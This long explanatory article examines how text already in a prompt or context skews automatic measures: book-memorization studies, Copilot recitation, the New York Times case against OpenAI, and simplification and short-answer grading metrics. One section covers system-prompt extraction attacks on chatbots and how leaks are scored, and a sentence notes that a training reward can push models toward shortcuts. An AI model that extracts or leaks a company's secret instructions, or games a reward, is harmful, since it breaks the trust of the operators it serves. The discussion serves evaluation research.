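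GPT-4o's passage for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah* is set at a dinner party where the guests discuss Barack Obama and race. In the first half, the model uses the people in the summary, including a balding white man and a Haitian woman, but invents most of what they say. It then reproduces about 200 words of the main character Ifemelu's speech from the novel, almost without interruption. The summary gives only the general argument of the speech.

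Cooper doesn't attribute runs of this length to reassembly. These runs don't go through the trimming step, but that hardly matters here because the summaries are paraphrases, and the unmodified GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words of a book when prompted with them.

The models also recited text that the prompt did not describe. Of GPT-4o's recited runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different excerpt than the one summarized in the prompt, compared with 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. A summary of one scene may share names and a few recurring phrases with another scene, but it can't supply more than 20 consecutive words of it. Liu and colleagues use this finding to study how models organize what they remember, but it is also some of their best evidence that the models weren't just repeating the prompt.

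A further experiment used both the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and the version trained to follow instructions. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%. The instruction-trained version's coverage of the tested books was 10.5% to 24.5%, which rose to 49.7% to 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. These scores also include short matches, but they fit the view that instruction training hides memorized text without deleting it.

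### How much of a book the models recalled

The total share of a book that the models recalled is much less certain. For an average book in the Murakami tests, it is probably above the 3% to 6% found by counting only passages that meet the usual minimum length, and below the 48.5% that the paper reports.

The lower figure is probably too low, because some short matches are parts of longer memorized passages. Suppose a model recalls a 64-word passage but gets every eighth word wrong. The grader would find eight matches of seven words each, and a 37-word minimum would reject them all. The higher figure includes common phrases and any text the models assembled from the plot summaries in their prompts.

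Liu and colleagues point to two patterns that might narrow the range. First, the models covered more of the books that were more popular, as measured by the number of ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.704). Memorization would produce this pattern because popular books appear more often online, while prompt echo alone would not. But popular books may also contain more common phrases. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 12.0% of *Fifty Shades of Grey* and 9.9% of *Twilight*, compared with 4.0% of Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*.

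The three models also largely agreed on which books they covered most and which words they reproduced. Their scores for each book had correlations of at least 0.90. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data. That may well be right for the long runs, but all three models also received the same summaries, which would lead them to assemble many of the same phrases. For Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, the three scores are 25.3%, 28.0% and 27.4%, and the longest run in a single passage is 19 words for every model. One would expect such close agreement without any long recall if common phrases and shared prompts produced most of the matches.

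Even a reliable coverage figure of 90% would not mean that someone could read 90% of the book. The covered words are scattered across many passages and mixed with invented text. Writing the summaries and putting the covered words in order both require a copy of the book. The longest continuous block of covered text is 3,761 words of *The Hunger Games*, but the program built it by joining matches from many passages, and the longest run in any one passage was 467 words. Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's passages for all 81 books cost at least $11,500 to generate, or about $140 a book, far more than the price of a paperback.

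Researchers could find out how much of the coverage reflects memory by using books published after the training cutoff as matched controls. Their summaries would be written in the same way, so any reassembly would raise their scores too. GPT-4o covered 57% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, one of the 81 test books. Its control could be Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*, which Cooper and colleagues used as a control for the same book. If GPT-4o covered 45% of the new novel, most of the 57% could be explained without memory of *The Da Vinci Code*, but if it covered only 15%, most of the 57% would probably be recall.

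## Code, articles and system prompts already in the context

When researchers write the whole prompt, as they did with the plot summaries, they know none of it is the model's own work. In everyday use, the model's context, meaning everything it can read before it answers, may include instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question, files the user has open, web pages the software fetched and the model's own earlier answers. Which of these a grader should exclude depends on the claim it is meant to test.

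If a coding assistant repeats a function from the user's open file, that is no evidence that it memorized the function in training, so a grader testing for memorization should exclude text that matches the file. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts before the user's first message and often wants to keep secret. A grader testing whether a chatbot leaks these instructions should exclude only text the user supplied, because excluding the system prompt too would hide the leaks.

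| Claim | Text that counts | Text to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant recited training code | Its suggestions, including earlier ones the user accepted | Code the user typed or pasted |
| A chatbot memorized a news article | Article text that was not in its context | Excerpts from the user, fetched web pages |
| A chatbot republished an article it fetched | Text from the fetched page | Excerpts from the user |
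| A chatbot leaked its system prompt | Text from the system prompt | Text from the user |

### Code in the user's file

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In an early analysis for GitHub (2021), Albert Ziegler studied how often it recites its training data. Nearly 300 employees had used Copilot in their daily work, and Ziegler took all 453,780 of its Python suggestions, which covered 396 "user weeks" (a user week is one week of use by one person).

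A program flagged a suggestion if it was part of a run of at least 60 "words" that also occurred in the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks count as words, so an average line has about ten, and 60 words is roughly six lines.

Code that the user had already written counted toward the 60-word threshold. If a programmer types 52 words of a common snippet and Copilot adds the last ten, the program flags the 62-word match. Ziegler shows a real case in which a short completion reached the threshold only because of the code before it.

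| Stage | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Match of at least 60 words with training code | 473 |
| Near-repeats of other flagged suggestions removed | 185 |
| Repetitive text, standard lists and routine code removed | 41 |

Ziegler calls the last 41 recitations, about one for every ten user weeks. None of the steps removed a match because the user had typed part of it, and Ziegler doesn't report how many of the 473 would have fallen below 60 words without the user's code. Readers could partly recount them from the published data, which lists the part of each suggestion that matched. But the data leaves out the surrounding code for privacy, so nobody outside GitHub can check whether Copilot copied a line from further up the file.

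Ziegler counts the user's code because the user may have written it with Copilot's help. If Copilot recites an 80-word function in four suggestions of 20 words each, a grader that excludes everything already in the file will miss all four. The better rule is to exclude what the user typed or pasted and keep accepted suggestions, but this only works if the editor records where each line came from.

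Another aim of the study was to build a tool that tells programmers when their code matches public code, so that they can give credit. For that purpose, a 62-word match matters no matter who typed most of it. The count should be ten words only when it is used to measure what Copilot memorized.

Copilot probably copied few of the 41 recitations from its prompt, because it mostly recited at the beginning of a file, when there was little to copy. In one case it suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a text that had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Barmina and colleagues later found that other models also often produced licences and other boilerplate when the prompt was empty. All 41 of Copilot's recitations matched code in at least ten public files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred.

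### Ordinary requests to chatbots

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much existing text appears in chatbots' answers to common requests, such as those for letters, explanations and reviews. They gave 3,696 prompts to 11 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the team searched ten terabytes of web text.

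A match had to be at least 50 characters long, or about nine words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, which the team puts at 150 to 200 characters. The *overlap rate* is the share of an answer's characters that lie inside matches. Average overlap rates ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

Some of these matches are distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", a string found on only a handful of web pages. Others are stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

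The prompts can contain web text too. One of the team's examples asks for an essay about the well-known saying that defines insanity as doing the same thing over and over, and an essay on that subject will naturally quote it. To allow for this, Aerni and colleagues shorten each match:

discounted length = (length of the match) − (longest common substring of the match and the prompt)

If the discounted length is still at least 50, every character in the match counts, including those that were in the prompt. The following cases are invented.

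| Length of match | Text shared with the prompt | Discounted length | Characters counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | One phrase of 60 characters | 30 | 0 |
| 120 | One phrase of 60 characters | 60 | 120 |
| 100 | Two phrases of 40 characters each | 60 | 100 |
| 52 | " of the " (8 characters with spaces) | 44 | 0 |

The result in the second row is deliberate, because the team assumes the model copied a phrase from the prompt unless the phrase is part of a much longer match. The third row shows a weakness in the formula. It subtracts only the longest shared phrase, so the match counts in full although only 20 of its characters are new. The trimming step in the plot-summary study would have removed both phrases. The rule is too strict in the last row, where a few very common words push a match below the minimum.

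The team also applied the measure to 72,839 real conversations and found similar overlap rates. They used only the first exchange in each conversation. In later exchanges, the context includes the model's earlier answers, and a grader would have to decide whether a sentence repeated from one of them is an echo or a recitation.

Discounting the prompt doesn't remove chance matches, so the team scored human writing the same way. They collected 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit, plus 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no match of 50 characters in any of the three groups, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5%.

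The human film reviews nevertheless had an *average* overlap of more than 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized. The team checked 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text and traced 101 of them to older reviews on IMDb and 21 to other websites.

This baseline shows that the models reuse more text than people do, but not how much of that text they memorized from particular documents. Chatbots write in a more uniform style than Reddit users, which produces more chance matches. In a comparison closer to a matched control, the team asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorization contributes to the overlap. But articles about the later events, which the models could not have read about, still had more than half as much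 overlap. The team used only 20 prompts of each kind, and some of the overlap in the later articles may be memorized phrasing from older news.

### Article excerpts in the New York Times case

The question of what a prompt contributed has also come up in court. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train language models without permission. With its complaint, it filed an exhibit of 100 examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4 reproduced long passages from its articles (The New York Times, 2023). For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and compared the output with the rest.

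OpenAI objected to the prompts from the start. According to Fortune (2024), the company called such recitation a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts. In a motion the next month, OpenAI (2024) accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. According to the motion, this took tens of thousands of attempts, and the Times still "had to feed the tool portions of the very articles" it wanted to obtain.

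The Times replied that it had prompted GPT-4 with only "the first few words or sentences" of its articles, and that the hacking charge was "as irrelevant as it is false" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times replies to OpenAI's motion to dismiss in testy exchange*, 2024). But the prompts vary in length. The one for an article about the facial recognition company Clearview AI is seven words long, while the one for an article about Apple's factories is about 240 words long and spans several paragraphs.

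Either way, the matches in the exhibit are not prompt echo. One prompt consists of the first 21 words of an article about Russian bounties on soldiers in Afghanistan, and GPT-4's output matches the article for about 150 words in a row. The prompt reveals the subject but doesn't contain those sentences. Even if the prompt raised the chance of guessing each next word to 90%, the model would get 150 words in a row right only about once in seven million attempts, so tens of thousands of attempts can't explain the result. As in a test of discoverable memorization, each excerpt used as a prompt stops before the target text begins.

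Echo does affect small parts of the exhibit. In an example about giant hornets, GPT-4 follows the article for several paragraphs and then invents a meeting of scientists, while the article describes a man who finds a dead insect on his porch. Both texts later mention "an Asian giant hornet", but the prompt had already named the species.

OpenAI's objection is much stronger as an argument about how often GPT-4 recites articles. The 100 examples show that it could do so, but not how many attempts failed or whether ordinary users would ever see such output. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, which would let both sides calculate a success rate if the record were complete.

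### Copied articles in chat logs

Experts for OpenAI and the publishers searched real conversations to estimate how often users receive copied articles. OpenAI summarized the results in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (September 2026). OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts put the rate between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The two longest copies mentioned in the brief are 29 and 43 words long.

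In chat logs, unlike in the exhibit, a model echoing its prompt could produce a match of any length. A user may paste in an article and ask for its most important quotations, and a good answer will repeat them exactly. A search that didn't exclude pasted text would count that answer as recited training data and so overstate the number of recitations.

A search can also exclude too much. If a user pastes the first paragraph of an article and the model supplies the second from memory, the second paragraph is recitation, but a search that discards every conversation containing a pasted excerpt would miss it. It is safer to remove only the matching text that the user supplied.

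Even a perfect count would not measure how much the model memorized, because few conversations have anything to do with these articles. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers concede more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations are unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI also filters outputs to block recited text, which lowers the count without changing what the model memorized. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs that predate the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

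Tests with deliberate prompts are better evidence of memorization, and OpenAI summarizes several. Its expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. With prompts designed to force recitation, he obtained an average of 2.3% of the text of 19 articles. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, with an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each. This is one side's account of the evidence. The percentages are small, but the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, so a small percentage can still mean many articles.

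ChatGPT can also fetch web pages while it answers, which puts articles into the context without any action by the user. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing this feature with training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers argue neither training nor fetching is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief arguing that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

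A grader also has to distinguish text a model recalls from training from text it repeats from its context. If ChatGPT repeats three paragraphs from a page it has just fetched, this is not evidence about its training data, but it is the evidence needed to support a complaint about fetching. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on either side's request for a decision without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

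### Scoring a leaked system prompt

In tests of system prompt extraction, the text to look for is in the context by design. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested 11 models with prompts they had chosen themselves, so they could compare each suspected leak with the real prompt. (This is Yiming Zhang, not the Zhang who led the work on counterfactual memorization.) The study used two scoring rules.

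The *exact* rule counts a leak if every sentence of the system prompt appears somewhere in the suspected leak. Checking sentence by sentence allows for models that add an introduction or number the lines. But a single change in capitalization makes a sentence fail, so there is also an *approximate* rule:

(longest common subsequence of prompt and suspected leak) / (length of prompt) ≥ 0.9

This is the recall part of ROUGE-L, measured in tokens, so extra text in the output doesn't lower the score.

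| Model | Leaks, exact rule | Leaks, approximate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

The choice of rule changes which model looks safest. Vicuna 1.5 13B has the lowest leak rate of all 11 models under the exact rule and the third highest under the approximate one. The approximate rule is more useful to a company that wants to know whether its secret has leaked, since a competitor can still use a copy with a missing capital letter.

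### Telling real leaks from invented ones

Outside a test, the person who obtains a suspected leak usually can't compare it with the real system prompt, and language models can easily invent a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues therefore check whether several outputs from the same service agree, assuming that a model is unlikely to invent the same text repeatedly. They trained a small language model on 16,000 outputs whose real prompts they knew. It estimates what share of the prompt an output contains, given the other outputs. They accept an output as real if the estimate is above 90%.

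They report *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that really are leaks. It was above 90% on all three collections of test prompts for every model in their main comparison except Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%.

A checker can have high precision and still have a high false-positive rate. If 95 of 100 suspected leaks are real and five are invented, a checker that accepts everything has a precision of 95% and a false-positive rate of 100%. In the real tests, more than 90% of the final guesses for six of the 11 models were real leaks on average under the approximate rule, so accepting every guess would also have given a precision above 90%. Alpaca-7B is a better test because only 67.9% of its guesses were real.

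An evaluator could measure the false-positive rate by running the same model with no system prompt, since any system prompt it then reported would be invented. This control would also test whether agreement between outputs is reliable evidence of a real prompt, because a model might well produce a stock opening like "You are a helpful assistant" every time, whether or not its instructions contain it.

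Zhang and colleagues could check their results for only one real service, Anthropic's Claude 3, because a version of its system prompt was public. The text they obtained was very similar to the public version, but it lacked three sentences and had one extra. Several outputs showed the same differences, so the team thinks the obtained text may have been accurate and the public version out of date. If so, a grader that used the public version as its reference would have marked down a correct result.

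### A question that shares a sentence with the system prompt

Customers often ask about topics covered in a company's system prompt, so their questions can contain some of the same text. Suppose a library's chatbot has this secret system prompt: "You answer questions for Harrow Lane Library. Loans last three weeks and renewals are free. Never mention the sale planned for March. Send complaints to the head librarian." A visitor copies "Loans last three weeks and renewals are free" from a poster in the library and asks whether it applies to films.

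To catch partial leaks, the library's grader reports a leak if any sentence of the system prompt appears in the answer. The table gives the results for three possible answers. To exclude the visitor's text, the grader removes the sentence about loans from both the answer and the system prompt, leaving three sentences to look for.

| Chatbot's answer | Nothing excluded | Visitor's text excluded | Whole context excluded |
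|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the loan rule covers films and repeats it | Leak (1 of 4) | No leak (0 of 3) | No leak |
| Recites the whole system prompt | Leak (4 of 4) | Leak (3 of 3) | No leak |
| Answers the question, then adds "Never mention the sale planned for March" | Leak (1 of 4) | Leak (1 of 3) | No leak |

Only the middle column gives the right result in all three cases. The grader reports a leak when the chatbot repeats a public poster if nothing is excluded, and it misses even a complete recitation if the whole context is excluded.

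The approximate rule would have cleared the first answer even without the correction, because the loan sentence has only eight of the system prompt's 28 words, or 29%, and the rule requires 90%. But the sentence about the sale has only seven, or 25%, so the rule would also miss the one disclosure that could embarrass the library. A threshold low enough to catch that disclosure would also flag the loan sentence, unless the grader corrected for the visitor's text.

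The same mistake can affect a live service. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returns an empty answer whenever the output shares five words in a row with the system prompt. On the library's website, that filter would block the harmless answer about films, because the visitor's question and the system prompt have eight words in common.

Excluding the visitor's text can also make the grader miss leaks. If a visitor guesses that the library is planning a sale in March and asks whether that's true, the chatbot can reveal the secret by answering "yes", and no string comparison will detect it.

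## Text rewriting and student answers

Text repeated from the prompt distorted automatic grading long before chatbots, especially for programs that rewrite text by simplifying sentences, paraphrasing them or correcting their grammar. Most words of a good answer are already in the input, so a program that returns its input unchanged will match much of the reference answer.

Suppose a program has to simplify "the physician administered the medication to the child", and the reference is "the doctor gave the medicine to the child". An unchanged copy of the original matches five of the reference's eight words, but it misses "doctor", "gave" and "medicine", the three simpler words the task called for.

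Trimming the input from the reference, as in a test of memorization, would not work here because the words "to the child" belong in the right answer. A program that dropped them would lose part of the meaning, so the grader has to reward keeping some words and changing others.

### Unchanged copies under BLEU

For years, researchers mainly graded simplification with BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation:

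BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of the output's single words that occur in a reference, p2 is the share of its word pairs that do, and so on up to runs of four words. BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. Evaluators usually multiply the result by 100. The copied sentence about the physician has p1 = 5/8, p2 = 2/7, p3 = 1/6 and p4 = 0. A single zero makes the score zero, so evaluators normally add the counts over an entire test set before computing the score.

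Copies of the input score extremely well across entire test sets. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, had four people split long sentences into shorter ones, a common way to simplify text, and compared the results with the unchanged originals.

| Output | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, eight references | Grammar, rated 1–5 | Meaning, rated 1–5 |
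|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 59.85 | 94.63 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Sentences split by people | 43.90 | 73.03 | 4.43 | 4.70 |

Human raters found the split sentences slightly less grammatical and less faithful, but these differences are much too small to explain a drop of more than 20 points.

Extra references raise the score of a copy because BLEU accepts an n-gram if any reference contains it. If a second reference for the example kept "physician" and "medication", and a third kept "administered", the copy would match on all eight words. *An Unsupervised Method for Building Sentence Simplification Corpora in Multiple Languages* (2021) reports that copies score 99.36 BLEU on TurkCorpus and 92.81 on ASSET. Both are standard test sets, with eight references per sentence in TurkCorpus and ten in ASSET.

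Sulem and colleagues also compared BLEU with human ratings for seven sets of outputs, none of which split sentences. With eight references, BLEU's rank correlation with the simplicity ratings was −0.59, so outputs that people found simpler tended to score lower. With only seven sets, this result could be chance (p = 0.08). But BLEU also had a correlation of 0.82 with a plain measure of similarity to the source, which suggests it mostly measured how little a program had changed the text.

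### A penalty for resembling the source

One correction is to subtract points for similarity to the input. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed a version of BLEU called iBLEU:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, references) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, source)

A smaller α punishes copying more. (Kassem and colleagues' penalty on prompts that resemble the target has the same form.)

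Sun and Zhou paraphrased English sentences by translating them into Chinese and back, and tuned the two translation programs together to maximize iBLEU. Two raters then each judged 100 outputs at each setting.

| α | BLEU against references | BLEU against source | Rated "almost same" wording as source | Rated "same meaning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 30.75 | 53.51 | 62 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 23 | 92 |
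| 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 20 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 9 | 60 |

The penalty reduced copying, but it also made the outputs less faithful to the original meaning. One source sentence was a headline about torrential rains that hit western India and left 43 people dead. Without the penalty, the program changed only "torrential rains" to "rainstorms". With the penalty set to 0.7, it wrote "Heavy rain in western india, 43 killed", which is a better paraphrase. Below 0.6, Sun and Zhou found the outputs completely incomprehensible.

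A mild penalty for overlap with the source can still leave copies ranked first. In the study of split sentences, the copy got a BLEU of 94.63 against eight references, and the human splits got 73.03. A copy has a BLEU of 100 against its source, so at α = 0.9 its iBLEU is 85.2 − 10, or 75.2. The splits would get at most 65.7, even if they shared nothing with the source. If their BLEU against the source were 75 (an assumed figure), α would have to fall below about 0.54 for them to beat the copy.

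This may be why iBLEU did not help when Sulem and colleagues tested it. With eight references, iBLEU and BLEU both had a correlation of −0.59 with simplicity.

### Separate scores for adding, keeping and deleting

In 2016, Xu and colleagues introduced SARI ("System output Against References and against the Input"). It compares the output with both the references and the input, and scores three operations separately.

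| Operation | N-grams involved | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Add | In the output but not in the source | A reference contains them |
| Keep | In both the source and the output | A reference keeps them |
| Delete | In the source but not in the output | A reference drops them |

For each operation, precision is the share of the program's choices that are correct, and recall is the share of the references' choices that the program also made. F1 combines the two with the same formula as ROUGE-L, 2PR / (P + R). Then:

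SARI = (F1 for adding + F1 for keeping + F1 for deleting) / 3

The program calculates this for n-grams of one to four words and averages the four results. With several references, keeping a word earns more credit if more of them keep it, so a copy of the input can't score well just because one reference changes little, as it can under BLEU.

If we count only single words, the copied sentence about the physician keeps all eight words and is right to keep five of them. Its precision for keeping is 5/8 and its recall is 5/5, so its F1 is 0.77. Its scores for adding and deleting are zero because it does neither, so SARI is 0.77/3, or 0.26. If the references both add and delete words, a copy can't score above one third under this formula.

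The table compares four outputs for the same source, again counting only single words. The first score is p1, the single-word part of BLEU, and the iBLEU scores here use p1 in place of BLEU.

| Output | p1 | iBLEU, α = 0.8 | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| the doctor administered the medication to the child | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| the lawyer sold the carpet to the child | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
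| the doctor gave the medicine to the child (reference) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

SARI correctly ranks the copy last, but it ranks the nonsense sentence about the lawyer and the carpet above a correct, if incomplete, simplification. The nonsense sentence gets full marks both for keeping "to the child" and for deleting the three difficult words, and loses points only for the words it put in their place. Including longer n-grams doesn't change the order.

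### Weaknesses of SARI

*Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) warns that SARI rewards deletion, so an ungrammatical or irrelevant output can score well. The team still used SARI to choose between versions of its model, but first discarded every version with a BLEU score below 20 on one dataset or 70 on another. The two measures complement each other because BLEU penalizes irrelevant text and SARI penalizes copies.

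Even a program that understands nothing can do well. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) includes a baseline that copies the source and cuts off the last 20% of its words. It achieves high SARI scores because it balances keeping and deleting. An evaluator who tested only a full copy would miss this. (The trick fails on the sentence about the physician, because the reference keeps the ending.)

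The human ratings collected by Sulem and colleagues also support SARI only modestly. Its correlation with simplicity was 0.52 for the seven sets of outputs without splits and fell to 0.26 when they added the sentences that people had split. Its correlation with preserved meaning was −0.86 for the seven sets, so the programs with the highest SARI scores tended to distort the text most.

Small differences between programs that calculate SARI can greatly change a copy's score. The original formula uses precision alone for deletion. A copy deletes nothing, so its deletion precision is zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose a value for it. The copy in the example scores 0.26 if that value is 0 and 0.59 if it is 1. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) warns that Hugging Face's version of SARI gives significantly different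 scores for some passages. The track's organizers used the original program because, to their knowledge, only that one had been shown to agree with human judgments.

### Measures in current use

Ten years after its introduction, SARI is still the usual measure for simplification. *SimpCue* (2026) uses it as the primary measure and also reports BLEU and two other similarity scores. Some developers now build SARI into their systems as well. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a program that generates several simplifications and picks one by approximating SARI's scores for keeping and deleting. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI as the training reward, although the paper acknowledges that it correlates poorly with human judgments. The team found no measure for Catalan that works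 without references. Using SARI as a reward makes its weaknesses more serious, because training can push a model toward any shortcut the reward allows.

Newer measures can again give high scores to copied text. One is LENS, a neural network trained on human ratings of simplifications. In *Simplify-This*, Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on three datasets, either after fine-tuning or with one of several prompts. The fine-tuned models generally had the highest SARI scores, while the prompted models often had higher LENS scores. But in many of the prompted cases with high LENS scores, more than half of the outputs were identical to the input. Anyone who looked only at LENS might have concluded that prompting worked better.

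Cohen and colleagues therefore report the share of identical outputs beside the other scores. This check is easy to run and understand, but a program can evade it by changing one word. They also asked 13 people to compare outputs from the prompted and fine-tuned models, after removing pairs that involved copying. The raters still preferred the fine-tuned models overall, so copying was not the prompted models' only weakness. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would copy.

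Other researchers use language models as judges. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) gives the judge the source sentence, four candidate simplifications and a list matching words in each candidate to words in the source. The judge can therefore detect when a candidate copies the source, unlike a program that compares the output only with a reference.

In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, Joseph Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of seven model judges. They argue that the human ratings behind earlier measures were unreliable. In one widely used collection, agreement between raters on simplicity was only 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another collection includes a "simplification" of a long sentence about a spacecraft that only replaces "thus" with "so". With clearer instructions and harder sentences, agreement between three expert raters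 rose to 0.67, and the seven models agreed almost as well, at 0.62. However, agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, since similar models may share biases.

In grammar correction, evaluators can avoid most of the problem by counting corrections instead of matching words. *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) reports precision, recall and F0.5, which combines the two but gives precision more weight. A program that returns a text with ten errors unchanged has made none of the ten corrections, so its recall is zero however many words match. The paper also reports GLEU, a variant of BLEU adapted to grammar correction.

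### Ignoring the question's words in student answers

Teachers have a similar problem with students who repeat the question. Programs that mark short answers usually compare the student's text with a reference answer, and both may contain words from the question.

Suppose the question is "Why do leaves look green?" and the model answer is "Leaves look green because chlorophyll reflects green light". The table shows the share of the model answer's words that each of two students matches, before and after the program excludes words that appear in the question.

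| Student's answer | All words | Question's words ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves look green because they are green | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Chlorophyll reflects that colour | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Before the correction, the student who explained nothing scores far higher. Removing "leaves", "look" and "green" from both the model answer and the students' answers reverses the order.

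Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea (2011), in *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures*, called this correction question demoting. They tested it on 2,273 answers from a university computer science course, which two people graded from 0 to 5. One question asked about the role of a prototype program in problem solving, and the reference answer was that it simulates parts of the desired software. One student wrote that a prototype program "is used in problem solving to collect data for the problem", and got a 1 and a 2. This shares almost no words with the reference answer, but a grader that compares meanings might give it credit because "program" is close to "software". Question demoting removes "program" before the comparison because the word appears in the question.

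Mohler and colleagues tried the correction with eleven similarity measures. The correlation with human grades rose for all eleven, by 0.019 on average and 0.046 at most, but even the best measure reached only 0.462. The typical grading error fell by an average of only 0.002 points on the five-point scale, and it rose for five of the measures. The higher correlations mean that the program ranked the answers more accurately, but it could still give them the wrong grades.

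Sultan, Salazar and Sumner (2016), in *Fast and Easy Short Answer Grading with High Accuracy*, built a stronger marking program and tested it on the same answers. The program calculates each similarity score both with and without the question's words, and learns from graded examples how much weight to give each. This is safer than always discarding the question's words, because the full comparison remains available. Removing question demoting lowered the program's correlation with the human grades from 0.592 to 0.571 and raised its typical error from 0.887 to 0.903 points. Only the part that matches words with similar meanings mattered more.

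The correction made a bigger difference in a German reading test for American university students. Ziai, De Kuthy and Meurers (2016), in *Approximating Givenness in Content Assessment through Distributional Semantics*, used a program that labels answers correct or incorrect. Ignoring the question's words raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 80.7% on answers from one university and from 74.2% to 81.2% at another, removing about a quarter of its mistakes. The difference may be bigger because language learners repeat more of the question when practising full sentences, but the studies used different measures, so their results are hard to compare.

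### Correct answers that must reuse the question

Question demoting fails when the question contains the answer. In an example from Ziai and colleagues, a question asks whether a flat is in a new building or an old one, and a student correctly answers that it is in a new building. Every word of that answer is in the question, so the program deletes the whole answer, has nothing left to compare, and marks the student wrong.

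They suggest switching the correction off for questions that offer a choice. This would restore credit for the right answer, but also for the words that both possible answers share. A student who wrote "the flat is in an old building" would match most of the model answer.

A broader filter can remove even more correct answers. Ziai and colleagues also tried ignoring words that are similar in meaning to the question's words. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.2 percentage points compared with the simpler filter. One question asked who elects a company's management board. The program rejected the correct answer, "the supervisory board", because it ignored the term as too similar to "management board".

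A more precise approach is to identify the part of the answer that responds to the question. Ziai and Meurers (2014), in *Focus Annotation in Reading Comprehension Data*, had two people mark this part in 422 student answers and in the model answers. The annotators left out words from the question unless those words distinguished one possible answer from another, so "new" would stay in the answer about the flat. With the question-word filter alone, the grading program was right 84.6% of the time. Adding one annotator's marked passages to the filter raised this to 90.3%, and adding the other's instead raised it to 89.3%.

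The marked passages also helped with words that were not in the question. One question asked what people do to protect a city's wells in winter. The model answer was that they encase twelve of the wells to protect them from frost and weather damage. A student wrote only that there is frost and weather damage in winter, perhaps copying the phrase from the reading passage. The question-word filter did not remove "frost" and "weather damage", and the program marked the answer correct. When it compared only the marked passages, it detected that the student had not mentioned encasing the wells.

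## Benchmark questions and bug reports that contain the answer

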